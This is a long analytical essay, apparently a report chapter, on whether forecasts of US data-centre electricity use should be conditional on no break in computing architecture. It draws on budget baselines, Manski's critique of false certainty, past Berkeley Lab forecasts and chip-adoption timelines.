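A forecaster can reply that the range was never meant to cover a break. Budget offices have worked this way for decades. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes a baseline that projects federal spending, revenues and deficits ten years ahead, assuming that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. Congress often changes those laws, so the projected budget rarely comes about. But the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The Better Budget Process Initiative* quotes CBO's explanation that the baseline is "not intended to provide a forecast of future outcomes" and serves as a neutral benchmark for measuring proposed changes.

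CBO's baseline works as a benchmark because it doesn't assume that Congress will extend temporary tax breaks, even though Congress has often extended certain ones when they were about to expire. A Senate Budget Committee briefing explains that if CBO assumed these extensions, the baseline would already include the lost revenue and hide the cost of extending the tax breaks. Similarly, estimating how much electricity a photonic chip would save requires a forecast without photonic chips for comparison. EIA takes a similar approach to its long-term outlook, which the agency's administrator describes in the foreword to *AEO2026 Narrative* (2026) as "alternative futures analysis, not a set of predictions".

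A conditional forecast also lets readers apply their own judgement about the condition. Someone who thinks a break has a 1% chance can lower their confidence in a 90% interval to about 89%, and someone who thinks it has a 20% chance can lower it to about 72%. If the forecaster had mixed in their own guess of 10% and published only the resulting interval, neither reader could remove that guess. The forecaster may also be the wrong person to make it, since someone who knows servers and cooling well may not know much about quantum error correction.

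The parallel with budgets is weaker than it looks, however. Congress can choose to keep current law in place, so the baseline shows members the result of a choice they could make, but a utility can't choose to have no architecture break. A statute also requires CBO to prepare its baseline under current law, whereas Smith and colleagues left out breakthroughs because they had no data to quantify them.

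Even in budgeting, the condition has exceptions where it would make the benchmark less useful. CBO (2021) explains that the law requires it to assume that some large programmes continue after they expire, including the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps poorer households buy food. Congress also extended expiring tax breaks so often that CBO published an additional projection based on current policy, according to the Senate Budget Committee. Forecasters of computing capacity could likewise keep their conditional forecast and publish another beside it when the condition fails often enough.

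### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski criticises policy forecasts that sound more certain than their evidence allows, a problem he calls "incredible certitude". In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) argues that researchers working with the same data can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which are harder to believe. He calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A forecaster who assumes that no break will occur can state a narrower range, but that range holds in fewer of the futures that could happen.

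One practice he criticises is "wishful extrapolation", in which a researcher assumes without good reason that the future will resemble the past in some respect. In drug approval, one of his examples, most final-stage trials last only two or three years, so regulators may judge a heart drug by its effect on cholesterol and blood pressure and assume that fewer heart attacks will follow. A forecaster who applies the power draw of today's GPUs to the chips of 2030 also assumes continuity. There are good reasons to do so for 2030, since buyers have already ordered some of the hardware that will be running then, but far fewer for 2050.

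Manski's main example of false certainty is CBO, which is awkward for the defence. In March 2010 the office told Congress that health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion through 2019. Its 25-page letter gave no range for it. For the decade after 2019, it offered only a "broad range" of savings, between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP, and its director explained that a year-by-year projection so far ahead would not be meaningful. Manski objects that uncertainty can't begin in the eleventh year. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, made different assumptions and predicted, also without a range, that the same legislation would raise deficits by $562 billion.

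This criticism concerns the single number CBO gave, and would apply even if the laws never changed again. A forecaster who states a condition and gives an honest range within it has answered most of it. Manski raises a harder objection in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018). He describes researchers who can't credibly predict the quantity people care about, so they report a confident figure for a different one. He counts this as incredible certitude only when the researchers or their readers mistake one quantity for the other.

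A conditional forecast is easy to mistake for an unconditional one. Planners want to know how much electricity will be used in 2030, but the forecaster estimates how much will be used if there is no break, such as a shift to quantum computing, before then. The difference hardly matters if a break is very unlikely by 2030, but treating the two as the same becomes less safe the further ahead the forecast goes.

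Manski argues that clients can handle forecasts with probabilities. He points out that most people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them, and that the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts with probabilities since 1996. Defenders of simple figures often say that clients can't cope with anything else, and the econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski in 1988 that "the client needs a point", meaning one number. Manski gives more weight to the argument that a shared assumption helps people coordinate, though he thinks it justifies false certainty only in limited contexts. That argument has some force for power grids, because a utility and a grid operator that plan from the same no-break forecast will at least make plans that fit together.

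Manski himself prefers to report results in layers, starting with the weakest assumptions. He and Daniel Nagin used this method on records of young offenders in Utah to study whether confinement leads to more reoffending than treatment without confinement. With no assumption about how judges choose sentences, they could conclude very little. The data suggest that confining everyone would increase reoffending if judges choose whichever sentence makes it least likely, but would reduce it if judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk. Readers could see which assumption led to which conclusion. In a layered capacity forecast, the no-break range would be the narrow layer, and a wider layer would allow for a break.

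### The chance that the argument is wrong

In a paper on catastrophic risks, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the law of total probability to the expert's own argument. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

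Suppose the expert puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the expert's figure. This is the coverage formula written for misses instead of hits, with "the argument is sound" standing for "no break occurs" and "disaster" for "demand falls outside the range".

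An argument can be flawed in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in its calculations. Ord and colleagues illustrate a flawed model with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. For a flawed theory, they cite Lord Kelvin's estimate, based on how the planet loses heat, that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin could not allow for the heat from radioactive decay because nobody yet knew about it. In both cases, both ends of the stated range came from an account that left out something important.

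Ord and colleagues conclude that calculating with the most extreme values that fit the known data isn't enough. The compounded Berkeley range is open to this criticism, because extreme values for known machines can't be used to work out the effect of a kind of machine the range leaves out.

Ord and colleagues point out that their argument matters most when the stated probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. If an expert puts the chance of some event at 10%, a small doubt about the expert's reasoning might change it to 10.001%, a negligible difference. Similarly, a break with a one in a thousand chance would lower the coverage of a 90% interval only to 89.9%. The effect is much larger for rare outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives demand a one in a thousand chance of falling below 300 TWh. If there is a 2% chance of a break, and half of all breaks would push demand that low, the true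 chance is about 1.1%, or eleven times as high.

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument could lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but a probability near zero has little room to fall, and one near 100% has little room to rise. A stated coverage of 90% is high enough that a possible break will usually lower it, whereas average demand could move either way.

An architecture break is also easier to deal with than most flaws because a forecaster can name it in advance, unlike an unnoticed error in the model or the arithmetic. Such errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found mistakes in roughly 88% of spreadsheets in actual use. A stated condition therefore deals with architecture breaks, but the rest of their criticism still applies.

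### When the condition gets lost

If a forecaster clearly states that a range holds only if no break occurs, and one then does, the forecast was not wrong. But readers still can't tell from that condition how likely a break is or how far it would move demand. Manski made a similar complaint about pandemic research in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, writing that the uncertainties were "well-recognized qualitatively" but not well measured. Readers may also overlook the condition. A research review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, warns that caveats in official statistics "may or may not be read and understood by their audiences".

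The 2024 Berkeley study by Shehabi and colleagues, for example, gave a scenario range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028 and put changes in the underlying technology outside its scope. The Italian news site Key4biz opened its report on the study, *Data center AI, negli Usa consumi elettrici fino al 12% del totale*, by saying that consumption in 2028 "sarà tra i 325 e 580 TWh" ("*will be* between 325 and 580 TWh"). That sentence turns a conditional range into a plain prediction, although the article later attributes other figures to the study's scenarios. This has done no visible harm so far, since the updated Berkeley reference case for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the range.

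Sometimes the publisher of a forecast, not a journalist, drops the conditions. The headline of the EPRI press release gives only the top of a range that runs from 9% to 17% of US electricity. To reach 17%, developers would have to finish every project now under construction or in advanced planning, plus 30% of those in early planning, and have them all fully operating by 2030. EPRI explains this in the body of the release. The headline's "could" is accurate, but readers can't tell from it how much has to go to plan.

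The New York Times likewise reported CBO's $138 billion estimate in 2010 without questioning it, as Manski notes, but CBO's letter gave no range. A journalist who reads only the executive summary and conclusion of the 2026 Berkeley study won't learn that it excludes breakthroughs. The conclusion mentions only "broader uncertainties" about technology innovation.

A forecast's condition is harder to leave out when it is part of the name. EIA renamed its reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline", so anyone who quotes the figure by name at least warns readers that it is not an ordinary prediction. Smith and colleagues could do something similar by calling their range a "current-technology range".

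## Past hardware shifts and the forecasts they upset

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have forecast the electricity use of US data centres four times, in 2007, 2016, 2024 and 2026. The first two forecasts are old enough to check against later estimates of actual use, which show that the 2007 forecast was much too high and the 2016 forecast was too low. A change in the machines or in how people used them explains much of the error in each.

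### Growth that stopped after 2007

In *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007) estimated that US data centres used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000. They projected more than 100 TWh for 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace. Peak load would rise from 7 GW to 12 GW, an increase they equated to the output of ten more power plants. They looked only five years ahead because the shipment forecasts went no further and because they thought change in the industry could reasonably be forecast over that period.

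Growth slowed almost at once. In the next Berkeley report, from 2016, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues estimated that data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. That implies use of about 68 TWh in 2011, so the 2007 projection for that year was roughly 50% too high.

Brown and colleagues had expected the number of servers to keep growing as it had since 2000. But annual growth in shipments fell from 15% in 2000–2005 to 5% in 2005–2010, and then to 3%. The recession cut sales sharply in 2009. Around the same time, operators adopted virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several.

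Virtualization saved a lot of electricity because most servers had little to do. The 2016 modellers put average utilization in 2010 at 14%, and they assumed that an idle server still drew 59% of its maximum power. For a typical server with a maximum of 330 watts, the average draw at 14% utilization is

330 W × (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.14) ≈ 214 W.

Four of these servers draw about 855 W. If one server takes over all their work, its utilization is 61%, including five percentage points for the extra software, and it draws

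330 W × (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.61) ≈ 277 W.

The same work then takes a third of the electricity, without any new kind of chip.

Companies also moved their computing from on-site server rooms to very large, or hyperscale, data centres run by firms such as Google and Amazon. In 2014 a typical server room used 2.5 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computing equipment, while a hyperscale data centre used 1.2. The 2016 modellers estimated that one hyperscale server could replace 3.75 servers elsewhere, because it was busier and needed no dedicated backup machine.

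These changes affected how many servers people bought for a given amount of computing, but they were not an architecture break, since the servers still ran on ordinary CPUs. Brown and colleagues had named server consolidation as a source of significant uncertainty and included it in three efficiency scenarios, which cut electricity use in 2011 by 23, 60 and 74 TWh.

A later estimate for 2010 came closest to the mildest of these scenarios, which implies roughly 80 TWh for 2011. The outcome therefore fell within the scenarios' range, though far from the current-trends projection. This was partly luck, because Brown and colleagues designed the scenarios to show what better practice could save, but the recession also lowered electricity use.

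The 2016 modellers also estimated how much electricity the industry would have used if it had stopped its energy-saving efforts in 2010. They held server utilization, idle power, cooling overhead and the wattage of disk drives and network ports constant, but let chips keep getting faster and more efficient. Electricity use would have been 60% higher in 2014. By 2020 it would have been 170% higher than in their central projection, or about 197 TWh instead of 73 TWh. That probably overstates the savings, because customers might have bought fewer services if running them had cost more. Even so, better use of ordinary hardware seems to have affected demand as much as many new architectures might.

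### The flat forecast of 2016

By 2016 the plateau had lasted several years, and the modellers expected it to continue. They projected 73 TWh for 2020, another 4% increase over six years. Berkeley Lab (2016) said the number of servers would grow by 40% between 2010 and 2020 while electricity use grew slowly.

The alternative scenarios were all below this projection. Better management of existing equipment would save 10% by 2020, moving most remaining servers to hyperscale data centres 25%, and adopting the best available practices 40%. The most effective combination would save 45%, leaving about 40 TWh. Only the frozen-efficiency calculation was above the central projection, and it held efficiency at a level the industry had already surpassed.

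The scenarios for 2020 therefore ran from about 40 to 73 TWh, with the central projection at the top. Like their predecessors, the modellers wanted to show how much electricity the industry could save, so they had little reason to model a surge in demand. But anyone who read the scenarios as a range of likely outcomes would have concluded that electricity use was unlikely to exceed the central projection.

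In the 2024 edition, Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centres used about 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Their estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than those in any 2016 scenario. They attribute this to the rise of AI, which the earlier scenarios did not capture.

The 2016 projection was close at first. Assuming even growth, it implies about 72 TWh for 2018, and the later estimate for that year is about 6% higher. Most of the increase came after the forecast ended in 2020. Extending the forecast's growth rate to 2023 would give less than 75 TWh, under half of the later estimate for that year.

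The comparison is also harder because Shehabi and colleagues revised the starting point, lowering their estimate of electricity use in 2014 from 70 TWh to about 60 TWh. Updated data showed slightly lower shipments, and more servers turned out to be in small company data centres, where they did less work and drew less power. The new model also gave a lower cooling overhead.

Another part of the revision corrected the 2016 modellers' assumption that the power draw of the most expensive servers would keep rising by about 7% a year, as it had from 2000 to 2007, and so be 60% higher by 2014. Manufacturers never shipped servers that drew this much power, so the assumption inflated the total, even though the most expensive servers were few. The extrapolation failed without any change of architecture.

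The 2016 forecast therefore started too high and grew too slowly, and the two errors partly cancelled out:

| | 2014 | 2018 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 forecast | 70 TWh | about 72 TWh | about 3% |
| 2024 estimate | about 60 TWh | about 76 TWh | about 27% |
| 2016 growth rate applied to the 2024 starting point | about 60 TWh | about 62 TWh | about 3% |

Actual use in 2018 was about 23% higher, not 6%, than the forecast growth would have given from the revised starting point. The 23% gap better measures what the modellers failed to foresee, because it excludes the error in their estimate of past use.

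Even the later estimates keep changing. In the 2026 update, Smith and colleagues report that US data centres used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, up 14% from 2023. That implies about 168 TWh for 2023, rather than the 176 TWh estimated earlier. Nobody meters all US data centres together, so the "actual" figure used to check a forecast also comes from a model, often a newer version of the one that produced the forecast.

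### Why the data did not show it coming

By 2016, researchers had been training neural networks on GPUs for several years, and operators could already buy GPU servers. A forecaster could have looked up their wattage, but it was hard to know how many of them people would want.

Shipment data gave forecasters little help in anticipating the growth in GPUs. The 2016 modellers obtained their data in late 2014, with server market forecasts to 2018, and extended the growth rate to 2020. According to the 2024 edition, yearly GPU shipments to US data centres stayed at about half a million or less from 2017 to 2019 and began to grow rapidly only in 2021, so someone extrapolating GPU sales in 2019 would still have missed most of the increase.

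The categories in the 2016 model would also have hidden the change. The model sorted servers by price into "volume", "midrange" and "high-end" machines, with separate power assumptions for each class. It had no class for accelerated servers, so a GPU server would have been grouped with similarly priced conventional machines. Shehabi and colleagues later switched to categories based on the number and kind of processors.

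### New hardware and new demand

Conventional servers, as well as GPUs, contributed a large part of the increase in electricity use since 2016. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that GPU servers used under 2 TWh in 2017 and over 40 TWh in 2023, while the electricity use of conventional servers doubled to nearly 60 TWh.

Electricity use would probably have outgrown the flat forecast even if nobody had bought a GPU server, though less abruptly. Cooling and power losses added about 40% to the electricity that computing equipment used in 2023, so the 40 TWh used by GPU servers comes to about 56 TWh with those losses included. Subtracting this from the total of 176 TWh leaves about 120 TWh, roughly twice the revised figure for 2014.

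This split isn't exact. Some conventional servers store data for AI models or run the websites through which people use them, so AI may also explain part of the growth in conventional servers. But the total number of servers began to rise in 2017, when GPU shipments were still low, so cloud services and other ordinary computing must explain some of the increase.

Separating the effect of the GPU from the effect of AI is even harder, because the hardware and the demand for neural-network training each helped to cause the other. GPUs made larger networks practical by doing arithmetic in parallel, and the success of those networks gave companies a reason to buy more GPUs. If the amount of training had stayed fixed, GPUs would have reduced electricity use, because they need far less energy than CPUs for that work.

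In 2016, foreseeing the demand for AI would have helped a forecaster more than foreseeing the hardware it would run on. A forecaster who knew only how efficient GPUs would become might well have lowered the capacity forecast. One who foresaw the demand but expected AI to run on CPUs would at least have raised it, though by the wrong amount.

### Breaks that add machines and breaks that replace them

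In 2018 US data centres had 16.3 million servers, almost all of them conventional. By 2024 they had 30.9 million, including 4.2 million accelerated servers, according to Smith and colleagues. The number of servers without accelerators also rose, by more than 10 million, so the accelerated servers added to the conventional fleet rather than replacing it.

Accelerated servers were still fewer than one in seven machines in 2024, well after they had started to drive national electricity use. They have such a large effect because each one uses far more power than a conventional server. Dividing power use in the 2030 reference case by the number of machines gives an average draw of about 2.1 kW for an AI server, roughly eight times the 0.26 kW for a conventional one.

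The GPU shift mostly added machines rather than replacing existing ones. When a new architecture takes on work that nobody did before, its growth depends on how fast manufacturers can build the machines and operators can find sites and power for them, and very little on the age of existing servers.

A new architecture can also replace existing machines by doing their work, as an efficient photonic chip might. The effect on electricity use then depends partly on how quickly operators retire the old hardware. An operator with two-year-old servers may keep running them even when something better is on sale.

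The distinction also affects whether a forecast is too high or too low. New machines that only add to the existing stock increase electricity use, however efficient they are, but machines that replace older ones can reduce it if they use less power for the same work.

Real shifts usually involve some of both. Smith and colleagues expect shipments of servers with four or more CPUs and no accelerators to fall below 0.5% of the total by 2030, because buyers now prefer accelerated servers for demanding work. GPUs have replaced CPUs for that work, but it is a small part of the market.

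Virtualization worked differently again, because operators could install it on servers they already owned and cancel planned purchases. The rate at which old hardware wears out is therefore a poor guide to how fast demand can fall when the change is in software.

### The clock speeds that never arrived

Chip makers have also made projections that failed. A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second, and for decades raising it was a main way to make computers faster. Industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan jointly wrote the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. Its 2001 edition put clock speeds at about 1.7 gigahertz (GHz) that year and projected about 11.5 GHz for 2010 and nearly 29 GHz for 2016, or growth of about 21% a year.

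Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and the company dropped its plans for a 4 GHz version the same year. In 2016 fast desktop processors still ran at about 4 GHz, one-seventh of the speed projected for that year.

The projection relied on a regularity that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had described in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor *k*. Its capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch, also falls by *k*, and it can switch *k* times as fast. The power it uses for switching is proportional to

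capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

After shrinking, the transistor's power becomes (1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k* = 1/*k*² of its old value. Its area also falls to 1/*k*², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Chip makers could pack in more transistors and run them faster without making the chip hotter.

This relation, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Transistors that switch on at a lower voltage leak more current when they are off, and this leakage had become a large part of the total power. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else follows the old rule, each transistor uses as much power as before, so halving its area doubles the heat per square millimetre. Even at a constant clock speed, that heat would rise by about 40%.

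When clock speeds stopped rising, chip makers kept shrinking transistors but used them to put several cores on each processor. That gave programmers a reason to divide their work into parallel parts, which also made GPUs more attractive. The end of rising clock speeds therefore helped bring about an architecture break, though it was not one itself.

A roadmap is partly a plan, so the gap isn't purely a forecasting error. The roadmap gave chip makers and their suppliers shared targets, and later editions lowered the ones for clock speed. But in 2001 a well-informed industry still extended a trend by 15 years when the physical relation behind it would hold for only a few more.

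A forecast of computing capacity based on clock speeds would have been badly wrong, but the change mattered much less for electricity forecasts. The 2016 Berkeley modellers found that the maximum power of a typical server stayed roughly constant from 2007 to 2015, so a forecaster who counted servers and watts could have ignored clock speeds.

### Whether long trends absorb new architectures

If some trends survive a change of hardware, a forecaster might be able to follow those trends and ignore what is inside the machines. The best-known evidence for this view comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compared the cost of standard calculations done by hand, with mechanical calculators and with successive generations of computers. He found that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual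 computing, depending on the measure.

Much of that improvement happened while the underlying hardware was changing. Engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, then put many transistors on one chip, and then a whole processor on a chip. Costs kept falling fast, though not at a constant rate. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 1955 could have been roughly right about the following decades without foreseeing the microprocessor.

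The exception is the change from mechanical and electromechanical calculators to electronic computers. Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. In an earlier, 2001 version of the study, he estimated that efficiency had improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2.3% a year. From 1940 to 2001, computing power grew by an average of 55% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 400 billion over those 61 years, compared with a factor of four at the old rate.

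Nordhaus's history therefore supports the counter-argument for several later transitions but refutes it for the first. The first matters more to a capacity forecaster than the others combined, because no reasonable range around the old trend would have contained the result. In each later transition, the new part did the same electronic switching as the old one but was smaller and cheaper, which was not true of the first.

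The history may also make trends look smoother than they did to people at the time. A long series mostly contains machines that worked and sold. Failed designs leave few points on the chart, so a reader can't see how often a promising technology fell short.

Another problem is that Nordhaus measured the cost of a calculation, not the total electricity that calculations use. A new architecture can leave the trend in efficiency almost unchanged while total demand departs completely from its earlier path, as the shift to GPUs shows. The trend in computing efficiency that Koomey and colleagues cite has been fairly steady since 2000. Over the same period, US data centre electricity use grew quickly, levelled off, and then grew by 18% a year between 2018 and 2023.

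The argument from long trends is therefore strongest for forecasts of performance per dollar or per watt. It supports forecasts in terawatt-hours much less, because they also depend on how much computing people will buy.

### How much a few cases can prove

These cases are memorable because the forecasts went wrong, which makes them a poor sample. A careful forecaster's 90% intervals should miss about one time in ten, and a critic who presented only the misses would make a sound record look bad. To learn how often hardware shifts upset forecasts, someone would also have to collect the forecasts that turned out well, including those made when a new technology attracted attention and then had little effect.

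The two Berkeley forecasts are not independent, because they cover the same country, share several authors and methods, and use shipment data from the same firm. They also failed in different ways. The outcome fell within the range of the 2007 scenarios, but the projection for current trends was far too high. The estimates for 2018 to 2020 fell outside all the 2016 scenarios.

Few of the cases are clear architecture breaks. Virtualization changed how operators used CPUs, and the end of Dennard scaling changed how engineers designed them. The shift to GPUs fits the definition best, but conventional servers supplied a large share of the growth that followed. The arrival of electronic computers was certainly a break, but it predates data centres and therefore any forecasts of their capacity.

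Forecasts can also fail for reasons unrelated to hardware. Shehabi and colleagues note that US utilities have consistently overestimated both peak and average electricity demand. A statistician can use a large collection of past errors to build wider forecast intervals, but the collection would mix errors caused by recessions, bad data and changes in technology, so it would not show how often a break in computing architecture occurs.

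The 2007 forecast shows that it is not always safe to project demand five years ahead, and the rise of the GPU shows that more efficient hardware does not always lower electricity use. But forecasters can't use either example to estimate whether the chance of another break by 2030 is 2%, 5% or 20%.

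## How quickly new hardware can change total demand

A forecaster who can't estimate the chance of a break can still estimate how much one could change total demand before the forecast ends. Operators have already bought or ordered some of the machines that will be running in 2030. A new kind of computer can't affect national electricity use until engineers have made it work, factories have built it in large numbers and operators have installed it. On this argument, new architectures won't have time to change total demand much within five years, so a five-year forecast can leave them out.

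The argument is mostly right for new hardware that replaces existing machines, but by a smaller margin than it seems, because a fast-growing fleet consists largely of new machines. The argument is weaker for hardware that adds to the fleet, as GPUs did.

### From a working device to factory output

Engineers first need a device that works. For a conventional digital chip, the slow part is the design, which ends with "tape-out", when the designers send the finished plans to a factory. Designing a high-performance chip usually takes two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) say they designed Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, in only nine months, partly because OpenAI's own models helped. They think this may be the fastest development of its kind. But engineers already know how to build digital chips,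 and getting a useful analog or quantum computer to work at all could take far longer.

A working device may also go years without a buyer. According to Google Cloud, Google considered making its own chip for neural networks in 2006, but the need became urgent only in 2013, when the company realised it might have to double its number of data centres to run them. Google then designed, built and installed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months.

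The next stage is turning the device into a product. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* explains that the first version of a complex chip rarely goes into production. Engineers test it, correct the design and order new masks, the stencils that print the circuit, and each round adds months. Google avoided this delay because its first TPUs worked without corrections. AI chips for cars typically reach volume production 12 to 18 months after tape-out (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's AI5 chip reached tape-out in April 2026, so on that schedule it would reach volume production between April and October 2027. Its successor, AI6, has already slipped by about six months because Samsung's newest production process yielded too many faulty chips.

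OpenAI and Broadcom had samples of Jalapeño running in a laboratory by June 2026 and plan the first installations by the end of the year. That would be quick, but the first installations alone would not give Jalapeño a large share of the market.

Manufacturing can then take longer than design. Existing factories can switch some of their production from GPUs if they can make the new chip, but a chip that needs different materials or processes requires a new factory. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". He was describing factories for chips that TSMC already knows how to make, so three to five years is probably optimistic for an unfamiliar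 technology.

### Software and data centres

Buyers also need software that runs on the new machine. Google's engineers had to invent a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Their slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, include this work in the 15 months and say the TPU was required to run existing applications written for CPUs and GPUs. Google had an advantage because it controlled both the chip and the applications. A company selling an unfamiliar chip to thousands of customers would have to persuade them to adapt their programs.

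Even Google moved its work to its own chips in steps. The first TPU only ran trained models. *The Design Process for Google's Training Chips* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google began training models on its own chips in 2017. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is also for running models, and OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia's GPUs for training. A new architecture may therefore take over one kind of work years before another, or never take over the other.

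The machine must also work within the power and cooling that the building supplies to each rack. Changes in layout can spread fairly quickly when the chips inside are familiar. Rack-scale servers, which share power and cooling across a whole rack, did not exist as a category in 2018, and Smith and colleagues expect them to make up nearly 17% of server shipments by 2030. A quantum computer that needs a very cold refrigerator would require larger changes.

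Nvidia's recent products show how quickly these stages can go when the architecture barely changes. In 2024 the Hopper generation still dominated GPU shipments. By early 2025 the next generation, Blackwell, brought in nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The generation after that, Vera Rubin, earned nearly $20 billion, almost a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended in October 2026. Large cloud companies got the new systems working in about a month, half the time they had needed for Blackwell, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports.

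Those products had existing software, customers and suppliers, so custom AI chips are a better guide to how fast a different design spreads. Custom chips made up only 27% of accelerator shipments in 2024, about nine years after Google installed its first TPUs. The market analysts behind the Berkeley study expect roughly the same share in 2030.

Existing suppliers can also slow the adoption of new hardware. By October 2026 Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies, and it expects to take up $272 billion of that by January 2028. It will want to sell the GPUs it makes with these supplies, and it could cut prices a long way if a rival appeared, because its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) was about 75%.

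### What two years of new machines could do

Suppose a new architecture gets through all these stages and takes over every accelerator sale in January 2029. The Berkeley inputs are enough to estimate roughly its effect in 2030, though Smith and colleagues did not make this calculation.

In their data, accelerator shipments grow from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. If growth is smooth, it is about 18% a year:

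| Year | Shipments (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.8 |
| 2027 | 11.5 |
| 2028 | 13.6 |
| 2029 | 16.1 |
| 2030 | 19.0 |
| Installed base at the end of 2030 | 70.0 |

If accelerators last five years, these five years of shipments make up the whole base. Machines from 2029 and 2030 account for 35.1 million of the 70 million, or half. That share would be 58% if accelerators lasted four years, and 40% if shipments did not grow. Rapid growth and short lifetimes both reduce the share of old hardware, so new hardware can change total demand faster.

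AI servers use 55% of data-centre electricity in 2030 in the reference case. If the new machines draw half as much power as the ones they replace, the fall in total electricity use is

0.50 × 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 14%.

That lowers the total from 649 TWh to about 560 TWh, which is still inside the Berkeley range of 521 to 843 TWh. If the new machines draw only a tenth as much power, the fall is

0.50 × 0.55 × 0.9 ≈ 25%,

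and the total is about 490 TWh, just below the range. To reach the lower edge, the new machines would have to use about 72% less power than the old ones.

The date of the takeover matters as much as the size of the saving:

| New architecture takes all sales from | Share of the 2030 base | Total if it uses half the power | Total if it uses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 27% | 600 TWh | 560 TWh |
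| January 2029 | 50% | 560 TWh | 490 TWh |
| January 2028 | 70% | 525 TWh | 425 TWh |
| January 2027 | 86% | 495 TWh | 375 TWh |

If a new architecture began taking every sale in 2030, it would replace only about 97 TWh of electricity use, so it could not push the total out of the range even if the new machines used no electricity. The same shift in January 2027 could push the total out of the range, but no architecture is ready to take every sale by then.

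The calculation treats all accelerators as drawing the same power, which is a fair approximation for this period because the Berkeley model keeps the rated power of most AI servers nearly constant after 2026. It also ignores AI servers without accelerators. Like the Berkeley model, it counts a machine that ships in 2030 as running for the whole year, although one that arrives in December would save very little that year. This overstates the effect of a break.

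Leaving out cooling understates the effect, because cooling and power losses add nearly 14% to the electricity that machines in AI data centers use. If this overhead falls in proportion to the machines' use, the totals for a takeover in 2029 become about 550 and 465 TWh. With the half-power machine, the total is still inside the range.

The number of machines also stays fixed in the calculation, which rules out rebound.

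### How plausible is a takeover by 2029?

On a schedule of 12 to 18 months from tape-out to volume production, a new chip would need to tape out by about the second half of 2027 to reach volume production by January 2029. Design usually takes two to three years, so work would have started between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. A team as fast as the one behind Jalapeño could start as late as the end of 2026. If the chip needed a new kind of factory, construction would have had to begin between early 2024 and early 2026 for the factory to reach full output in time.

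So the technology would have to be in development already, and probably suited to existing factories. Even then, reaching volume production is much easier than winning every sale. If it instead won 10% of accelerator sales in 2029 and 30% in 2030, still far faster growth than that of custom AI chips, it would make up about a tenth of the installed base in 2030. If it used a tenth of the usual power, total electricity use would fall by about 5%, to 615 TWh. Cutting the assumed lifetime of accelerators by a year would change the total more.

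Operators might speed up the change by scrapping working GPUs early, a possibility the Berkeley model leaves out. But replacing all 70 million accelerators would take more than three and a half years of production even at the 2030 rate, so factory output would limit how many machines operators could scrap without losing capacity. Operators can also reuse old machines. An engineer told the Berkeley modellers that servers used for training may later move to secondary clusters, which extends their working lives.

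A new machine that does the work of many GPUs would be an exception. Factories would need to make far fewer new machines, and old hardware could quickly become uneconomic. The calculation assumes that one new machine replaces each old one. This is reasonable for a more efficient AI chip but could be badly wrong for a quantum computer on a problem that suits it. A national total would fall sharply only if such problems made up a large part of data centre work, but AI servers mostly run neural networks.

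### Forecasts for 2035 and 2050

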